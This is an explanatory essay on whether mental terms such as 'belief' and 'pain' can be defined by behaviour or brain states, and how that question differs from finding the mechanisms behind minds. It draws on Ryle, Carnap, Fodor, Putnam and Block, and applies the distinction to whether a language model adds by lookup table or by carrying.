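# Defining mental terms by behaviour and explaining minds by mechanisms

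## What is the difference between defining a mental term and explaining what it names?

Mental terms are words that describe minds, such as "belief", "understanding", "jealousy" and "pain". Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what these terms mean and about what causes the things they name. The disagreement about meaning is whether a claim such as "Ann believes it will rain" can be restated, with nothing left out, as a claim about what Ann does and would do, or about the state of her body. They also disagree about whether Ann's belief and the rest of her mental life come from mechanisms, meaning parts whose activities and organisation together produce that mental life, and whether investigators can find and describe those parts.

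The dispute over what mental terms mean took its modern form in the 1930s, when some philosophers proposed to restate all talk of minds as talk of actual and possible behaviour, a view called logical (or analytical) behaviourism. Psychologists were already arguing about what their field should study. John B. Watson's 1913 manifesto urged them to study behaviour instead of inner experience, and B. F. Skinner later excluded inner physiological processes from psychology too, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* recounts. Both disagreements have now returned over language models, the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Answers about meaning are easily confused with answers about causes, and an example from school arithmetic shows how they differ.

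### Two devices that add

Suppose we define "can add two-digit numbers" as "gives the right sum for every pair of numbers from 00 to 99". There are 10,000 such pairs, counting 47 + 38 and 38 + 47 separately. This definition is behavioural, meaning one that states what a term means by mentioning only what a system does, or would do, in given circumstances. It has to include what a system would do because no one will test every pocket calculator on all 10,000 sums.

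One device consists of a table of 10,000 stored sums. Given 47 and 38, it goes to row 47 and column 38 and prints the entry there, 85. Another device stores only the 100 sums of single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and a rule for carrying. Given 47 and 38, it looks up 7 + 8, gets 15, writes the 5 and carries the 1. It then looks up 4 + 3, gets 7, adds the carried 1 and writes 8, so its answer is also 85.

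Both devices satisfy the definition. A tester who types in two-digit sums and reads off the answers can't tell which device they are using. But the explanations of why each device answers 85 to 47 + 38 have little in common. The table returns 85 because somebody stored it in the cell for that sum, while the other device breaks the problem into columns and works through them.

The big table has no entry for 347 + 238, and extending it to cover every pair up to 999 would take another 990,000 entries. The carrying device gets 585 by repeating its step on one more column, without storing any new sums. Damage also affects the two differently. One wrong entry in the big table makes one answer wrong, but a wrong entry for 7 + 8 in the carrying device makes 199 of the 10,000 answers wrong. These are the 100 sums with 7 and 8 in the right-hand column and the 100 with 7 and 8 in the left-hand column,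 less one because 77 + 88 is in both groups.

The objection that the table doesn't *really* add may be right, but it is an objection to the definition, which could be revised in two ways. It could require correct sums for numbers of any length, which is still a behavioural definition and one that no table can satisfy, however big. Or it could require the device to work through the columns, which would make the definition no longer behavioural because it would specify how the device reaches the answer. People disagree about whether mental terms include a requirement of this second kind, and the best-known test case is an imagined machine that holds conversations by looking up stored replies.

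### The question of meaning and the question of mechanism

Philosophers usually state a definition as a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary for being an X if nothing is an X without meeting it, and sufficient if anything that meets it is an X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of Cockneys, traditionally defined as all and only the people born within the sound of Bow Bells. On this definition, birth in that area is both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney. On what Shaffer's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* calls the orthodox account, analytic philosophy aims to find such conditions for more difficult words.

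A definition must do more than give necessary and sufficient conditions. It must also state something people know once they have learned the word. Being H₂O is necessary and sufficient for being water, at least to a chemist, but people used the word "water" perfectly well for centuries before chemists discovered this by investigation. Anyone who has learned the word "Cockney" in its traditional sense, however, already knows that Cockneys come from within earshot of Bow Bells, though they would have to measure how far the sound of the bells carries on a still night.

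The question of meaning is whether the meaning of a mental term gives necessary and sufficient conditions for applying it, stated purely in terms of behaviour or physical states. Answering it, if that is possible, takes reflection on how people use the word and what they would say about imagined cases. The question of mechanism is whether parts that investigators can find and describe produce the thing the term names through what they do and how they are organised. Answering this question requires taking things apart, or at least doing experiments.

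Most behavioural definitions of mental terms rely on dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. Glass is brittle even if nothing ever hits it, because calling it brittle means that it would break if something did. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle treated many mental words in the same way. In Place's (1999) reconstruction of this analysis, in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, a statement about a disposition is an "if–then" statement. The "if" part gives the conditions, and the "then" part gives the expected response. On this analysis, saying that Ann believes it will rain means, among much else, that if she goes out, she will take an umbrella. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this implies that someone who attributes a belief is describing what a person might do in particular situations, not reporting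 an internal state.

Brittleness also shows that defining a term well doesn't explain the mechanism behind what it names. A window pane and a dry biscuit are brittle in the same sense, but a materials scientist would explain differently why each one snaps, and neither explanation is part of what "brittle" means.

The two questions are also distinct within behaviourism, though behaviourists did not always separate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on behaviourism distinguishes analytical behaviourism, the claim that mental terms can and should be replaced by behavioural ones, from psychological behaviourism, the claim that psychologists can explain behaviour without mentioning anything inside the organism. The entry treats these claims as logically distinct. Someone could accept the first and still study the brain to find out how behaviour comes about.

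### Fodor's two stories

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017), one of the main critics of behaviourism, explained the distinction using an advertising slogan for Wheaties, a wheat-flake cereal. He asked what makes Wheaties "the breakfast of champions". The discussion takes up a few pages in the introduction to his book *The Language of Thought* (1975), and Tanney (2009), in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, quotes its main passages to criticise them.

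The question "What makes Wheaties the breakfast of champions?" can be answered with what Fodor called a conceptual story. Wheaties is the breakfast of champions because a non-negligible number of champions eat it, which is all it takes for the slogan to be true. There may also be a causal story, for which Fodor suggested, not very seriously, the vitamins in the flakes or a special springiness in their molecules. The word "makes" covers both. If a nutritionist wants the causal story, it is true but unhelpful to answer that many champions eat Wheaties, because that doesn't explain why they do.

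Fodor then generalised the point. Suppose that a condition C is conceptually sufficient for a property P, so that, given what P means, anything that meets C has P. Suppose also that an individual *a* in fact meets C. It normally makes sense to ask for a mechanistic explanation of why *a* has P, and such an explanation would be one answer to "What makes *a* exhibit P?" Saying that *a* meets C may be another kind of answer, but it is not normally a mechanistic explanation.

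In the arithmetic example, C is giving the right sum for all 10,000 pairs, P is being able to add two-digit numbers, and *a* is either device. The carrying device gives all the right sums, which is a good reason to say that it can add but doesn't explain how it does so. The same reason would apply to the stored table.

The meaning of some terms already mentions a cause. Sunburn is skin damage caused by the sun, so anyone who states the condition for having sunburn also names a cause of the damage. Tanney gives other cases in which a concept provides a reason to look for mechanisms. For example, if a heart is by definition whatever pumps blood round an organism, it is reasonable to open up different animals and look for the pump. An investigator can therefore learn what to look for from a term's meaning, even when she cannot learn from it what she will find.

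Fodor's mental example is rational choice. He described a person who considers which actions are open to her, works out the probable consequences of each, ranks those consequences, and acts on the ranking and the probabilities together. He conceded that none of this is part of what "rational" means. The conceptual story requires only that behaviour correspond in the right way to belief, and, in Fodor's words, it "doesn't care about the character of the processes" that produce the correspondence, so angels might be rational by reflex. But he thought human beings may, as a matter of empirical fact, need a process like the one he described, and psychologists can try to find out what it is.

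He had already concluded in the introduction that, even if behaviourists were right that every kind of behaviour has necessary and sufficient conditions in terms of stimulus and response, one could still hold that an organism's internal states cause and explain its behaviour.

That much seems correct, since defining a capacity gives no reason to think that nothing is left to explain. But the argument doesn't show where the explanation lies. Tanney objects that champions may eat Wheaties because the makers pay them to endorse it, in which case springy molecules would be irrelevant. She also defends Ryle's older argument that intelligent action cannot always depend on prior acts of reasoning.

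### Four positions

Some philosophers treated defining a mental term and explaining what it names as the same task, partly because they feared having to accept an immaterial soul. In *Psychological Explanation* (1968), which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* quotes at length, Fodor observed that philosophers who wanted to reject an immaterial mind had usually tried to show that truths about behaviour logically imply truths about mental states. They wrote as though anyone who refused to define minds by behaviour would have to accept an immaterial mind. Fodor replied that one can hold that mental states are inner causes of behaviour, and that behaviour does not define them, without supposing that they belong to anything other than a physical body.

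Once the questions are separate, each can have a yes or a no, and that makes four positions.

| Can behavioural or physical terms give the meaning? | Do mechanisms that can be found produce the thing? | Holder or near-holder |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Ullin Place, for beliefs |
| Yes | No | Gilbert Ryle, nearly |
| No | Yes | Jerry Fodor |
| No | No | René Descartes, and later defenders of a separate soul |

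Philosophers' actual views don't always fit neatly into these categories. Place gave a behavioural account only of beliefs and other states that are about something, and he took sensations to be brain processes. This combination is coherent, but it has a drawback, which Braddon-Mitchell (1998) explains in *Behaviourism, analytic*. If Brad's jealousy just is his tendency to behave jealously, it cannot cause that tendency, because nothing causes itself. Something in Brad's brain may well cause the tendency, but then that brain state, not his jealousy, would explain his jealous behaviour.

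Ryle is the hardest to place. He thought the hidden inner workings that philosophers since Descartes had put behind behaviour were a myth. But according to Place, he passed no judgement on what a science of psychology should study instead, so his "no" is more a denial that mental words describe hidden mechanisms than a denial that brains have any. Tanney disputes the "yes" as well. She reads Ryle as mapping the many uses of mental words, and says he never looked for necessary and sufficient conditions in terms of stimulus and response. Skinner is firmer about leaving mechanisms out, and Gallistel (1998), in *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific*, refers to radical behaviourism's "strictures against inferred mental mechanisms". These strictures limit what psychologists may put into their theories, and a psychologist can obey them and still believe that there are mechanisms in the head.

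Fodor's "no" also needs explaining, because he did think that a mental state has a characteristic causal role, and he was willing to define mental states by such roles. But he expected psychologists to discover the roles by experiment, and did not think that anyone could read them off the meanings of everyday words. He also doubted that any truths hold by meaning alone; *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work* (Rey 2018) lists the rejection of such truths among his main proposals. Anyone who shares this doubt will answer "no" to the question of meaning for nearly every word, including "brittle", but that answer does not affect the question of mechanism.

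Few recent philosophers have denied both that behaviour defines mental terms and that mechanisms explain minds, though some still do. *Ryle and Descartes*, from the Gifford Lectures, opens by proposing to defend the soul as "some reality altogether other than the body", and admits that many consider this view demolished. A dualist of this kind can accept that the body is full of mechanisms, but denies that they produce thought.

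### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network (a very large arrangement of simple numerical operations) that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed list. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each token on the list coming next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a paragraph.

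The operations depend on numbers called parameters, and large models have billions of them or more. The parameters start out random, so the model's first predictions are random too. Training runs the model over enormous quantities of text, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and changes every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Developers usually then train the model further on examples of helpful replies and on ratings of its own replies, so that it acts as an assistant instead of only predicting text.

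After training, a network's parameters normally stay fixed, but its activations, the numbers it computes between the input and its prediction, change with each input. Researchers with access to a model can record all the activations. They can also alter some and see how the output changes, which nobody can do nearly as completely in a living brain. But recording the activations isn't enough to understand them. Engineers choose the network's design and training procedure, but no one writes in a rule for carrying the 1 when adding. If a model has learned such a rule, someone has to find it among the activations.

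If a model continues "47 + 38 =" with "85" and gets the other 9,999 pairs right too, it can add two-digit numbers by the definition given above. Training of the kind just described corrects a model based on its output, so a stored table and a carrying procedure would work equally well on any sum in the training text. The right answers alone therefore don't show whether the model contains a table, a carrying procedure, or some mixture of the two.

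The same holds for "understands" and "believes", except that these words have no agreed definition. A model may explain a joke, or keep stating throughout a long conversation that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Whether it understands the joke or has a belief about Canberra depends first on what those words mean. Researchers can start studying what in the network produces this behaviour before anyone agrees on the definitions.

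## Can mental terms be defined by behaviour?

Logical behaviourism, the most ambitious attempt to define words such as "belief" and "pain" by behaviour, took its method from mathematics. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had treated numbers as sets, so that two is the set of all sets with two members. Anyone uneasy about treating numbers as objects could then do arithmetic while talking only about sets. Hilary Putnam, in *Brains and Behaviour*, a paper he read in December 1961, described logical behaviourism as the same move applied to minds. On his account, the philosophers of the Vienna Circle, who wanted to rid science of untestable claims, proposed to treat mental events as constructions out of behaviour. Putnam also noted that logicians had reduced numbers to sets in detail, but nobody had ever worked out even one way of reducing minds to behaviour.

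What the supposed logical behaviourists actually proposed was less tidy than this, and a good deal of it wasn't about behaviour.

### Toothache, excitement and a gardener

In a 1935 article, Carl Hempel listed the conditions under which someone could verify the sentence "Paul has a toothache", and offered the list as a translation of the sentence. Some items are what one would expect from a behaviourist, such as the things Paul says and the gestures he makes. But Crawford points out in *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory* that the list also includes Paul's blood pressure, his digestion and processes in his central nervous system.

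*Psychology in Physical Language* (1932–33; in English in the anthology *Logical Positivism*), by Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, compares the sentence "Mr A is now excited" with one about a wooden support, "This support is firm". Carnap argued that to call the support firm is to attribute to it a physical structure that keeps its shape under a light load and bends without breaking under a heavier one. The speaker needn't know what the structure is. Similarly, to call Mr A excited is to attribute to his body, especially his central nervous system, a structure that goes with a fast pulse and fast breathing, and that leads him to make agitated movements and give vehement, unsatisfactory answers to questions.

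Carnap expected physicists to accept his account of the support and most psychologists to reject his account of Mr A. The psychologists would object that excitement is more than a state of the body, even if the two always go together. He replied that one might as well suppose that the support has an occult firmness behind its physical structure. Nobody could test for the extra firmness, or for the extra excitement in another person, and Carnap held that a sentence means no more than what people can test about it.

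Carnap also considered an argument from analogy. When I behave angrily I have a special feeling, so another person who behaves angrily probably has one too. He compared this with finding matches in one box and concluding that a similar box also contains matches. That conclusion is reasonable because someone can open the second box and look. On the view he was attacking, no one could make a comparable check on another person's anger.

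Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) belongs to a different tradition, which studied everyday language and had little interest in remaking it for science. In a passage Place quotes, Ryle describes a gardener who expects rain and therefore leaves the watering can in the toolshed, keeps his coat handy and plants out more seedlings. The belief is a disposition that can show itself in many other ways too, so none of these actions is the belief itself. Ryle took a similar view of understanding. You would withdraw your claim to have understood an argument if you found you couldn't paraphrase or illustrate it. You would also accept that someone else had understood it if they could answer every examination question about it, even if they reported no "click of comprehension".

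### How empirical were the translations?

Crawford thinks that Hempel and Carnap did not hold the view textbooks usually attribute to the logical behaviourists, that reflecting on the meaning of "toothache" is enough to show that a sentence about toothache is equivalent to some sentence about behaviour. Reflecting on the word cannot show what happens to Paul's blood pressure when he has a toothache. Someone has to measure it, and Crawford takes it to be obvious that Hempel knew this.

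The confusion comes partly from the word "translation", which Carnap used in an unusually wide sense. He called two sentences logically equivalent if each follows from the other by logic alone, and physically equivalent if each follows from the other by logic together with laws of nature. Either relation was enough for a translation. In a 1933 letter to the philosopher Herbert Feigl, he applied this to the sentence "N. has a visual image of a house". He wrote that "The organism of N. is in the state of house-imagining" is logically equivalent to it, but that a description of an electrochemical condition in N.'s body would be only physically equivalent. The first translation adds no information about behaviour or physics, and the second could not be given until physiologists had identified the condition.

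Carnap proposed translating statements about character into statements about handwriting by collecting many samples and calculating how strongly features of the script correlated with the writers' traits. Even if graphology works, this method doesn't establish what "generous" means.

Crawford is clearly right about the nervous system, since both men mention it in their examples. I think his claim that the translations were empirical needs some qualification, because Carnap's argument against a hidden excitement is not an experimental result.

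It depends on his principle about meaning, that a sentence means no more than what people can test about it. He could also give his account of "excited" while admitting that physiologists didn't yet know which processes were involved. In his view, this limited how anyone could describe Mr A's bodily state, but "excited" still referred to that state.

Jaegwon Kim questioned whether such a loose translation achieves much, since a lawful correlation between toothache and a state of the nerves is compatible with dualism. A separate mind might change in step with the body. Crawford answers that Hempel and Carnap weren't trying to refute dualism. They regarded the dispute between dualists and materialists as a pseudo-problem, and wanted only a common language in which scientists could check one another's claims.

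Ryle did connect mental terms by meaning to behaviour that anyone can observe, but he didn't try to remove mental words from his descriptions of that behaviour. He agreed with his dualist opponents that physics, chemistry and physiology can't by themselves describe a person's thinking, feeling and purposive action. For example, describing someone as bedding out seedlings already implies that they are acting on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* therefore rejects the standard reading, on which he translates mental statements into statements about behaviour.

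It is hard to find anyone who held the strong thesis that statements about the mind can be translated, by their meaning alone, into statements purely about behaviour. The thesis is still worth testing, because some of the reasons it fails also count against more cautious versions.

### The match that never touched water

Many mental words seem to name dispositions, and Carnap (1936) showed in *Testability and Meaning* that the obvious definition of a disposition fails even for a non-mental term like "soluble in water".

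Let W(x, t) mean that x goes into water at time t, let D(x, t) mean that x dissolves at t, and let S(x) mean that x is soluble. The obvious definition is:

S(x) ≡ ∀t [W(x, t) → D(x, t)]

In words, x is soluble if and only if, at every time t, if x goes into water at t, then x dissolves at t. In the logic Carnap used, an "if–then" statement is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false, so it is true whenever its "if" part is false.

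If a wooden match burned up yesterday without ever touching water, W(match, t) is false for every t, so the statement in square brackets is true for every t. By the definition, the match was therefore soluble, and so was everything else that never went into water, such as a brick that always stayed dry.

The same thing happens with beliefs. Suppose that "Ann believes it will rain today" meant "whenever Ann goes out today, she takes an umbrella", and "Ann believes it will stay dry today" meant "whenever Ann goes out today, she leaves her umbrella at home". If Ann spent the day in bed, both conditions would hold because she never went out, so she would believe both that it will rain and that it will stay dry.

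Carnap's remedy was to move the test condition to the front. He called the result a reduction sentence:

∀x ∀t [W(x, t) → (S(x) ≡ D(x, t))]

In words, if anything goes into water at any time, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves at that time. A sugar lump that dissolves in water is soluble, and a pebble that doesn't dissolve is not. The match never goes into water, so W(match, t) is always false and the formula is true whether or not the match was soluble. The formula therefore no longer implies that the match was soluble, but it doesn't imply that it was insoluble either.

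Scientists can reduce the number of undecided cases by adding laws. Carnap suggested the law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood have been in water without dissolving, so by this law the match was insoluble too. If no sample of a substance has ever been in water, its solubility remains undecided until someone finds another law that covers it.

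Carnap thought that scientists want to leave open whether untested things are soluble. They could stipulate by definition that everything untested is soluble, or that everything untested is insoluble, but they would have to retract the definition whenever a new discovery contradicted it. With reduction sentences, they can respond to a discovery by adding another reduction sentence.

A word introduced by a reduction sentence can't be eliminated. A definition of "soluble" would let us replace the word wherever it occurs, but a reduction sentence provides no replacement when the word is applied to untested things. Carnap accepted the same result for mental words. In a 1938 passage that Crawford quotes, Carnap wrote that "angry" couldn't yet be defined by outward signs, because a person with strong self-control might suppress them.

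When a word has several tests, each with its own reduction sentence, the sentences together imply a claim about the world. Carnap's example was the strength of an electric current, which physicists can measure by the heat it produces, the movement of a magnetic needle or the silver it deposits from a solution. The reduction sentences for these tests together imply that the needle and silver measurements will agree, which experiments could refute.

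Suppose we give "believes it will rain" two tests in this way. If Ann is asked whether it will rain, she believes it will if and only if she says yes. If she goes out, she believes it will if and only if she takes an umbrella. Together these imply that whenever Ann is asked and goes out, she says yes if and only if she takes an umbrella. That is false of anyone who has said yes and then forgotten their umbrella. Physicists' tests for electric current agree well enough for the method to work, but everyday tests for belief often don't.

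Another way to deal with the match is to say that it *would not* have dissolved if it had gone into water. Ryle's dispositional statements are about what would happen in this sense, and they aren't true merely because nobody carries out the test. In *Mental Acts* (1957), Peter Geach complained that philosophers based their analyses on "would" statements although no adequate logic for them existed. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis later developed such logics, so this complaint has lost much of its force.

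Even so, a statement about what a thing would do can be true when the thing lacks the disposition that the statement was supposed to define. In 1994 C. B. Martin described a device he called an electro-fink, which makes a dead wire live at the moment a conductor touches it. A current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, but the wire isn't live until then.

### The umbrella and the wish to stay dry

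Even if someone solves the problem of untested cases, they must still decide which behaviour to write after "then". Suppose Ann believes it is raining. She will take an umbrella when she goes out only if she wants to stay dry and also believes that umbrellas keep rain off, that the thing in the hall is an umbrella and that it isn't broken. If she likes walking in the rain, the same belief will lead her to leave the umbrella behind.

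Repairing the definition by adding a desire makes it circular. Suppose we define her belief that it is raining as a tendency to take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry. "Wants" is a mental word, so the definition is no longer purely behavioural. If we try to define the wish by behaviour, we have to say that a person who wants to stay dry takes an umbrella if she *believes* it is raining, which uses the belief we were trying to define.

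Geach objected that leaving the watering can in the shed doesn't show that Ryle's gardener expects rain unless he also wants the garden to do well. Ryle's readers assume he wants this because he is a gardener, but he might be a disgruntled servant who wants the plants to die. Geach's other example was Samuel Johnson, who did penance by standing bareheaded in the rain in Uttoxeter market-place. If Johnson arrived before the shower and waited for it, he was acting on his belief that rain was coming, but nobody could have recognised this without knowing that he wanted to do penance.

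Words such as "believes", "wants" and "expects" describe states that are about something, and philosophers call such words intentional. In the 1950s, Roderick Chisholm argued that attempts to explain these words by behaviour either fail to pick out the right cases or use another intentional word.

The list of conditions also has no end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ryle describes the standard objection that a slight change in the circumstances can defeat any proposed translation. If we add "unless the umbrella is broken", the translation still fails for a woman who has promised to lend her umbrella to her sister.

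Place replies on behalf of the behaviourist that beliefs and desires may be dispositions that produce predictable behaviour only in combination. He compares them to voltage and resistance, which together determine the current in a wire, according to Ohm's law. Twelve volts will drive three amps through a resistance of four ohms, but only two amps through six ohms. Nobody can predict the current from the voltage or the resistance alone, yet both are legitimate physical properties.

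This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that beliefs can't be dispositions because no single belief leads to any particular action, but it doesn't help with translation. A physicist can connect the wire to a standard battery and work out its resistance from the current, but an investigator can't give Ann a standard desire and work out her beliefs from what she does. Perhaps the nearest thing to a standard desire is the method Frank Ramsey described in 1926 for calculating strengths of belief and desire together from a person's choices between bets. But the method works only if the person understands the bets and believes that the experimenter will pay, so it too depends on mental conditions.

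Ryle can instead reply that he never promised to do without mental words. If his aim is to show how "believes", "wants" and "expects" are related, we should expect each to appear in the explanation of the others. This answers the charge of circularity, but only because he isn't offering the behavioural definition that his critics were attacking. Later philosophers tried to keep the definition and avoid the circularity by defining beliefs and desires together, by their causal roles.

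### Polio and the super-spartans

Putnam's objection goes further than Geach's. He argued that the meaning of "pain" does not guarantee any connection with behaviour, not even that people in pain *normally* wince or cry out. He thought that by 1961 no philosopher still believed mental talk could be fully translated into behavioural talk, but that many held the weaker view that the meaning of "pain" guarantees at least some connection of this kind.

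Putnam began with the names of diseases. Doctors first identified polio by its symptoms and later discovered that a virus causes it. They then said that some patients who had shown all the symptoms, but didn't have the virus, had never had polio. This makes sense if "polio" had always meant the disease that is normally responsible for those symptoms, but not if it meant the symptoms themselves. Putnam thought that "pain" works similarly, and that pains are normally the causes of wincing and groaning. A cause isn't a construction out of its effects, so a statement about pain is not a disguised statement about behaviour.

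A behaviourist may answer that "polio" *did* mean the symptoms, and that doctors changed its meaning when they adopted the virus as their test. Putnam replied that this misinterprets what doctors used to say. If "polio" had meant the symptoms, doctors who said "I believe polio is caused by a virus" would have been wrong, because some cases with those symptoms had other causes. A doctor who saw every textbook symptom and said "this may not be polio" would have been contradicting himself.

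Putnam then imagined a community of "super-spartans", who have trained themselves to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They don't wince, sweat or grit their teeth. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but they think showing it is disgraceful. They will still admit to being in pain, in a pleasant, even voice.

The behaviourist can point out that super-spartan children presumably still cry. So Putnam supposed that, after millions of years, the children are born speaking the language, knowing their multiplication tables and sharing their parents' views about pain. He thought it absurd to conclude that these people can't feel pain. One of them might give up the code, begin to wince, and tell us that his pains are no worse than before. A behaviourist who accepts his winces as proof that his species feels pain would have to say that, if he had never lived, it would have been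 improper to attribute pain to any of them.

These super-spartans still report their pains, and a behaviourist might define pain by those reports. In the last version, which Putnam called the X-world, they no longer report pain, and they pretend not to know the word "pain" or what it refers to. An X-worlder may think that he will scream if the agony lasts another minute, and that this would disgrace his family, but he doesn't say or show anything. If this story contains no contradiction, then "X is in pain" doesn't imply any statement about X's behaviour, even one qualified by "normally" or "probably".

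Putnam expected the behaviourist to call the story untestable and therefore absurd, like the suggestion that everything in the universe doubled in size last night. He answered that even the doubling might be detectable. If the speed of light stayed the same, for example, light would seem to travel at half its usual speed this morning. The X-worlders' behaviour can't distinguish them from people who don't know what pain is, but investigators could look inside them.

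A correlation between pain and an electrical "spike" in human brains wouldn't be enough to show that X-worlders feel pain, because their brains might be different. Putnam imagined that scientists discover waves coming from human brains and find a fairly simple code that turns them into sentences expressing people's unspoken thoughts. If the same code turned the waves from X-worlders' brains into coherent complaints about pain, coincidence would be a poor explanation. Astronomers reason similarly when they infer from lines in the spectrum of sunlight that the sun contains cadmium, although nobody has tested on the sun whether heated cadmium produces those lines.

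The behaviourist may then object that Putnam now uses "pain" to mean whatever goes with a certain brain state. Putnam denied this, because further evidence could make him give up the connection between pain and that state. Scientists might find a second kind of wave, which only X-worlders produce, and decode it as gloating over how well the first kind had fooled the Earthlings. Putnam would then doubt that the first kind showed what X-worlders felt. No such discovery could count against the connection if he had made it true by definition.

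A better reply for the behaviourist, I think, would be to appeal to dispositions again.

The X-worlders *would* scream if they stopped caring about their families' honour, and a person who felt no pain would not. But caring about honour is itself a mental condition, so this reply has the same problem as the umbrella example: it defines one mental term by using another. Without that condition, there may be no circumstances in which an X-worlder would behave like someone in pain.

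The super-spartan story has less force against Place, whose behavioural account left out sensations, and against Ryle, who reluctantly conceded that pains and tingles are private events. There could also be super-spartans about belief, who expect rain but are determined never to show it. It is harder, though, to imagine what expecting rain would amount to if it never affected anything they did. Carnap's self-controlled angry man, published more than twenty years before the super-spartans, falls somewhere between these two cases.

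### Behaviour as evidence

The umbrella example and Putnam's X-world story make a strong case against translating mental statements into statements about behaviour alone, but they don't show that behaviour is poor evidence about minds. Wincing is good evidence of pain, just as a rash is good evidence of measles even though "measles" doesn't mean "rash". Putnam's story itself depends on behavioural evidence. His scientists can trust their code for brain waves only because they have checked it on human beings, by comparing the decoded sentences with what people are thinking. Except in their own case, they learn what people are thinking from what those people say and do.

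The meanings of mental terms may also be tied to behaviour more loosely. Putnam allowed that we could explain "pain" as the feeling that people normally express by wincing or saying "ouch". If that explanation is right for a community, some of its members must at some time have winced or said "ouch" when in pain, or they couldn't have come to use the word as we do. He insisted only that this is a condition for *talking* about pain in our way, not for there being any pain. So someone could hold that learning the word "pain" involves learning what people in pain tend to do, even though no particular pain has to produce any of that behaviour.

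Ryle's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads it, requires only that people can often settle a disagreement about, say, whether a colleague is vain by pointing to things he has said and done. This doesn't always work, and it doesn't yield a definition of "vain". But a theory on which nobody could ever tell whether a colleague was vain would be about something other than what we call vanity.

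### Quine's choice

In section 45 of *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine asked what should happen to intentional words if they can't be defined in other terms. He agreed with Chisholm that the vocabulary of believing, wanting and meaning can't be explained without using some of the same vocabulary. Franz Brentano had made a similar claim in the nineteenth century and concluded from it that the mental is different in kind from the physical.

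Quine saw two ways to respond. One could conclude that intentional words are indispensable and that there should be an independent science of the states they describe, or that the words have no sound basis and such a science would have no subject matter. He chose the second because of his work on translation. There he had argued that two manuals for translating a foreign language could each fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and yet give incompatible accounts of what they mean. He thought that nothing further could make one manual right and the other wrong, and that the same is true of competing accounts of what people believe.

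He regarded sentences like "Ann believes it is raining" as indispensable in daily life and was content to go on using them. But in a description of the ultimate structure of reality, he would include only the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms, not Ann's belief.

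## Can they be defined by causal role or by brain states?

Quine's account of reality included bodies and behaviour but not beliefs. Other philosophers who thought people were wholly physical wanted to keep mental states, and tried to locate them in the brain. Ullin Place explained beliefs in terms of behaviour, but argued in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956) that sensations are processes in the brain. J. J. C. Smart defended the same view of sensations in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959). Their proposal became known as the identity theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the view that each type of mental state is identical with a particular type of neural state.

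### A discovery about sensations

Place and Smart claimed that sensations are brain processes, but not that the word "sensation" means "brain process". They compared this to the discovery that lightning is an electrical discharge. People could use the word "lightning" long before anyone knew this. Similarly, someone who has never heard of neurons can report an after-image, the patch of colour that lingers after looking at a bright light. If Place and Smart are right, that person is reporting a brain process without knowing it.

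Two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "lightning" and "electrical discharge" do. So the difference in meaning between "sensation" and "brain process" doesn't show that sensations aren't brain processes. But identity theorists, who hold that they are, still have to explain what reports of sensations mean. Smart suggested that someone who reports an orange after-image is saying, roughly, that something is going on in her like what goes on when she is awake, her eyes are open and there is a well-lit orange in front of her. She identifies it by its usual cause, without saying whether it happens in a brain or in a soul. Later philosophers developed this idea into definitions of mental states by their causes and effects.

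### Feigl's two senses of "physical"

Herbert Feigl, another early identity theorist, pointed out that the word "physical" is ambiguous. In *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1958), he distinguished two senses, using labels from Paul Meehl and Wilfrid Sellars.

A term is physical₁ if it describes something that different observers can check, or if its meaning connects it logically, at least with some probability, to terms that do. "Magnetic field" is physical₁ because physicists' postulates connect it with things they can observe, even though nobody sees the field itself. Feigl thought that all theoretical concepts in science, including those of psychology, are physical₁ in the same way. Physical₂ terms are a narrower group, the theoretical terms that suffice to explain lifeless nature.

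The two senses would apply to different things if living bodies obeyed laws that physicists never need for stones and stars. Feigl imagined a billiard table where a mischievous boy keeps pushing the balls, so that Newton's laws and the starting positions no longer predict where they will go. A force that acted on nerves as the boy acts on the balls could be physical₁, since experimenters could detect its effects, without being physical₂. Feigl guessed that no such force exists, but he admitted that the guess was bold and risky and thought that only evidence could settle the matter.

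Feigl held that intelligence is clearly definable in physical₁ terms. He called the question of whether sentience (having feelings at all) is also definable in them "perhaps the central perplexity" about mind and body. To show why, he used the astronomer Arthur Eddington's example of a Martian who has no compassion or piety, and supposed that this Martian can predict every word and gesture of the people at an armistice ceremony. Feigl thought the Martian would lack only the feelings and the ability to recognise and name them from experience. It is hard to say whether anyone who lacks these could still know everything "grief" means. If not, every physical₁ definition of "grief" leaves something out.

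### One state, many realizers

Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) gives the complete rules for a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. The machine has two internal states, S1 and S2, and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

| | In S1 | In S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel goes in | No drink; switch to S2 | Drink; switch to S1 |
| Dime goes in | Drink; stay in S1 | Drink and a nickel back; switch to S1 |

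A machine in S2 is, in effect, holding five cents of credit. One manufacturer might use a raised lever for S2 and another an electric charge. Both machines follow the table, which specifies S2 only by what leads to it and what it leads to, so defining S2 as a raised lever would be a mistake.

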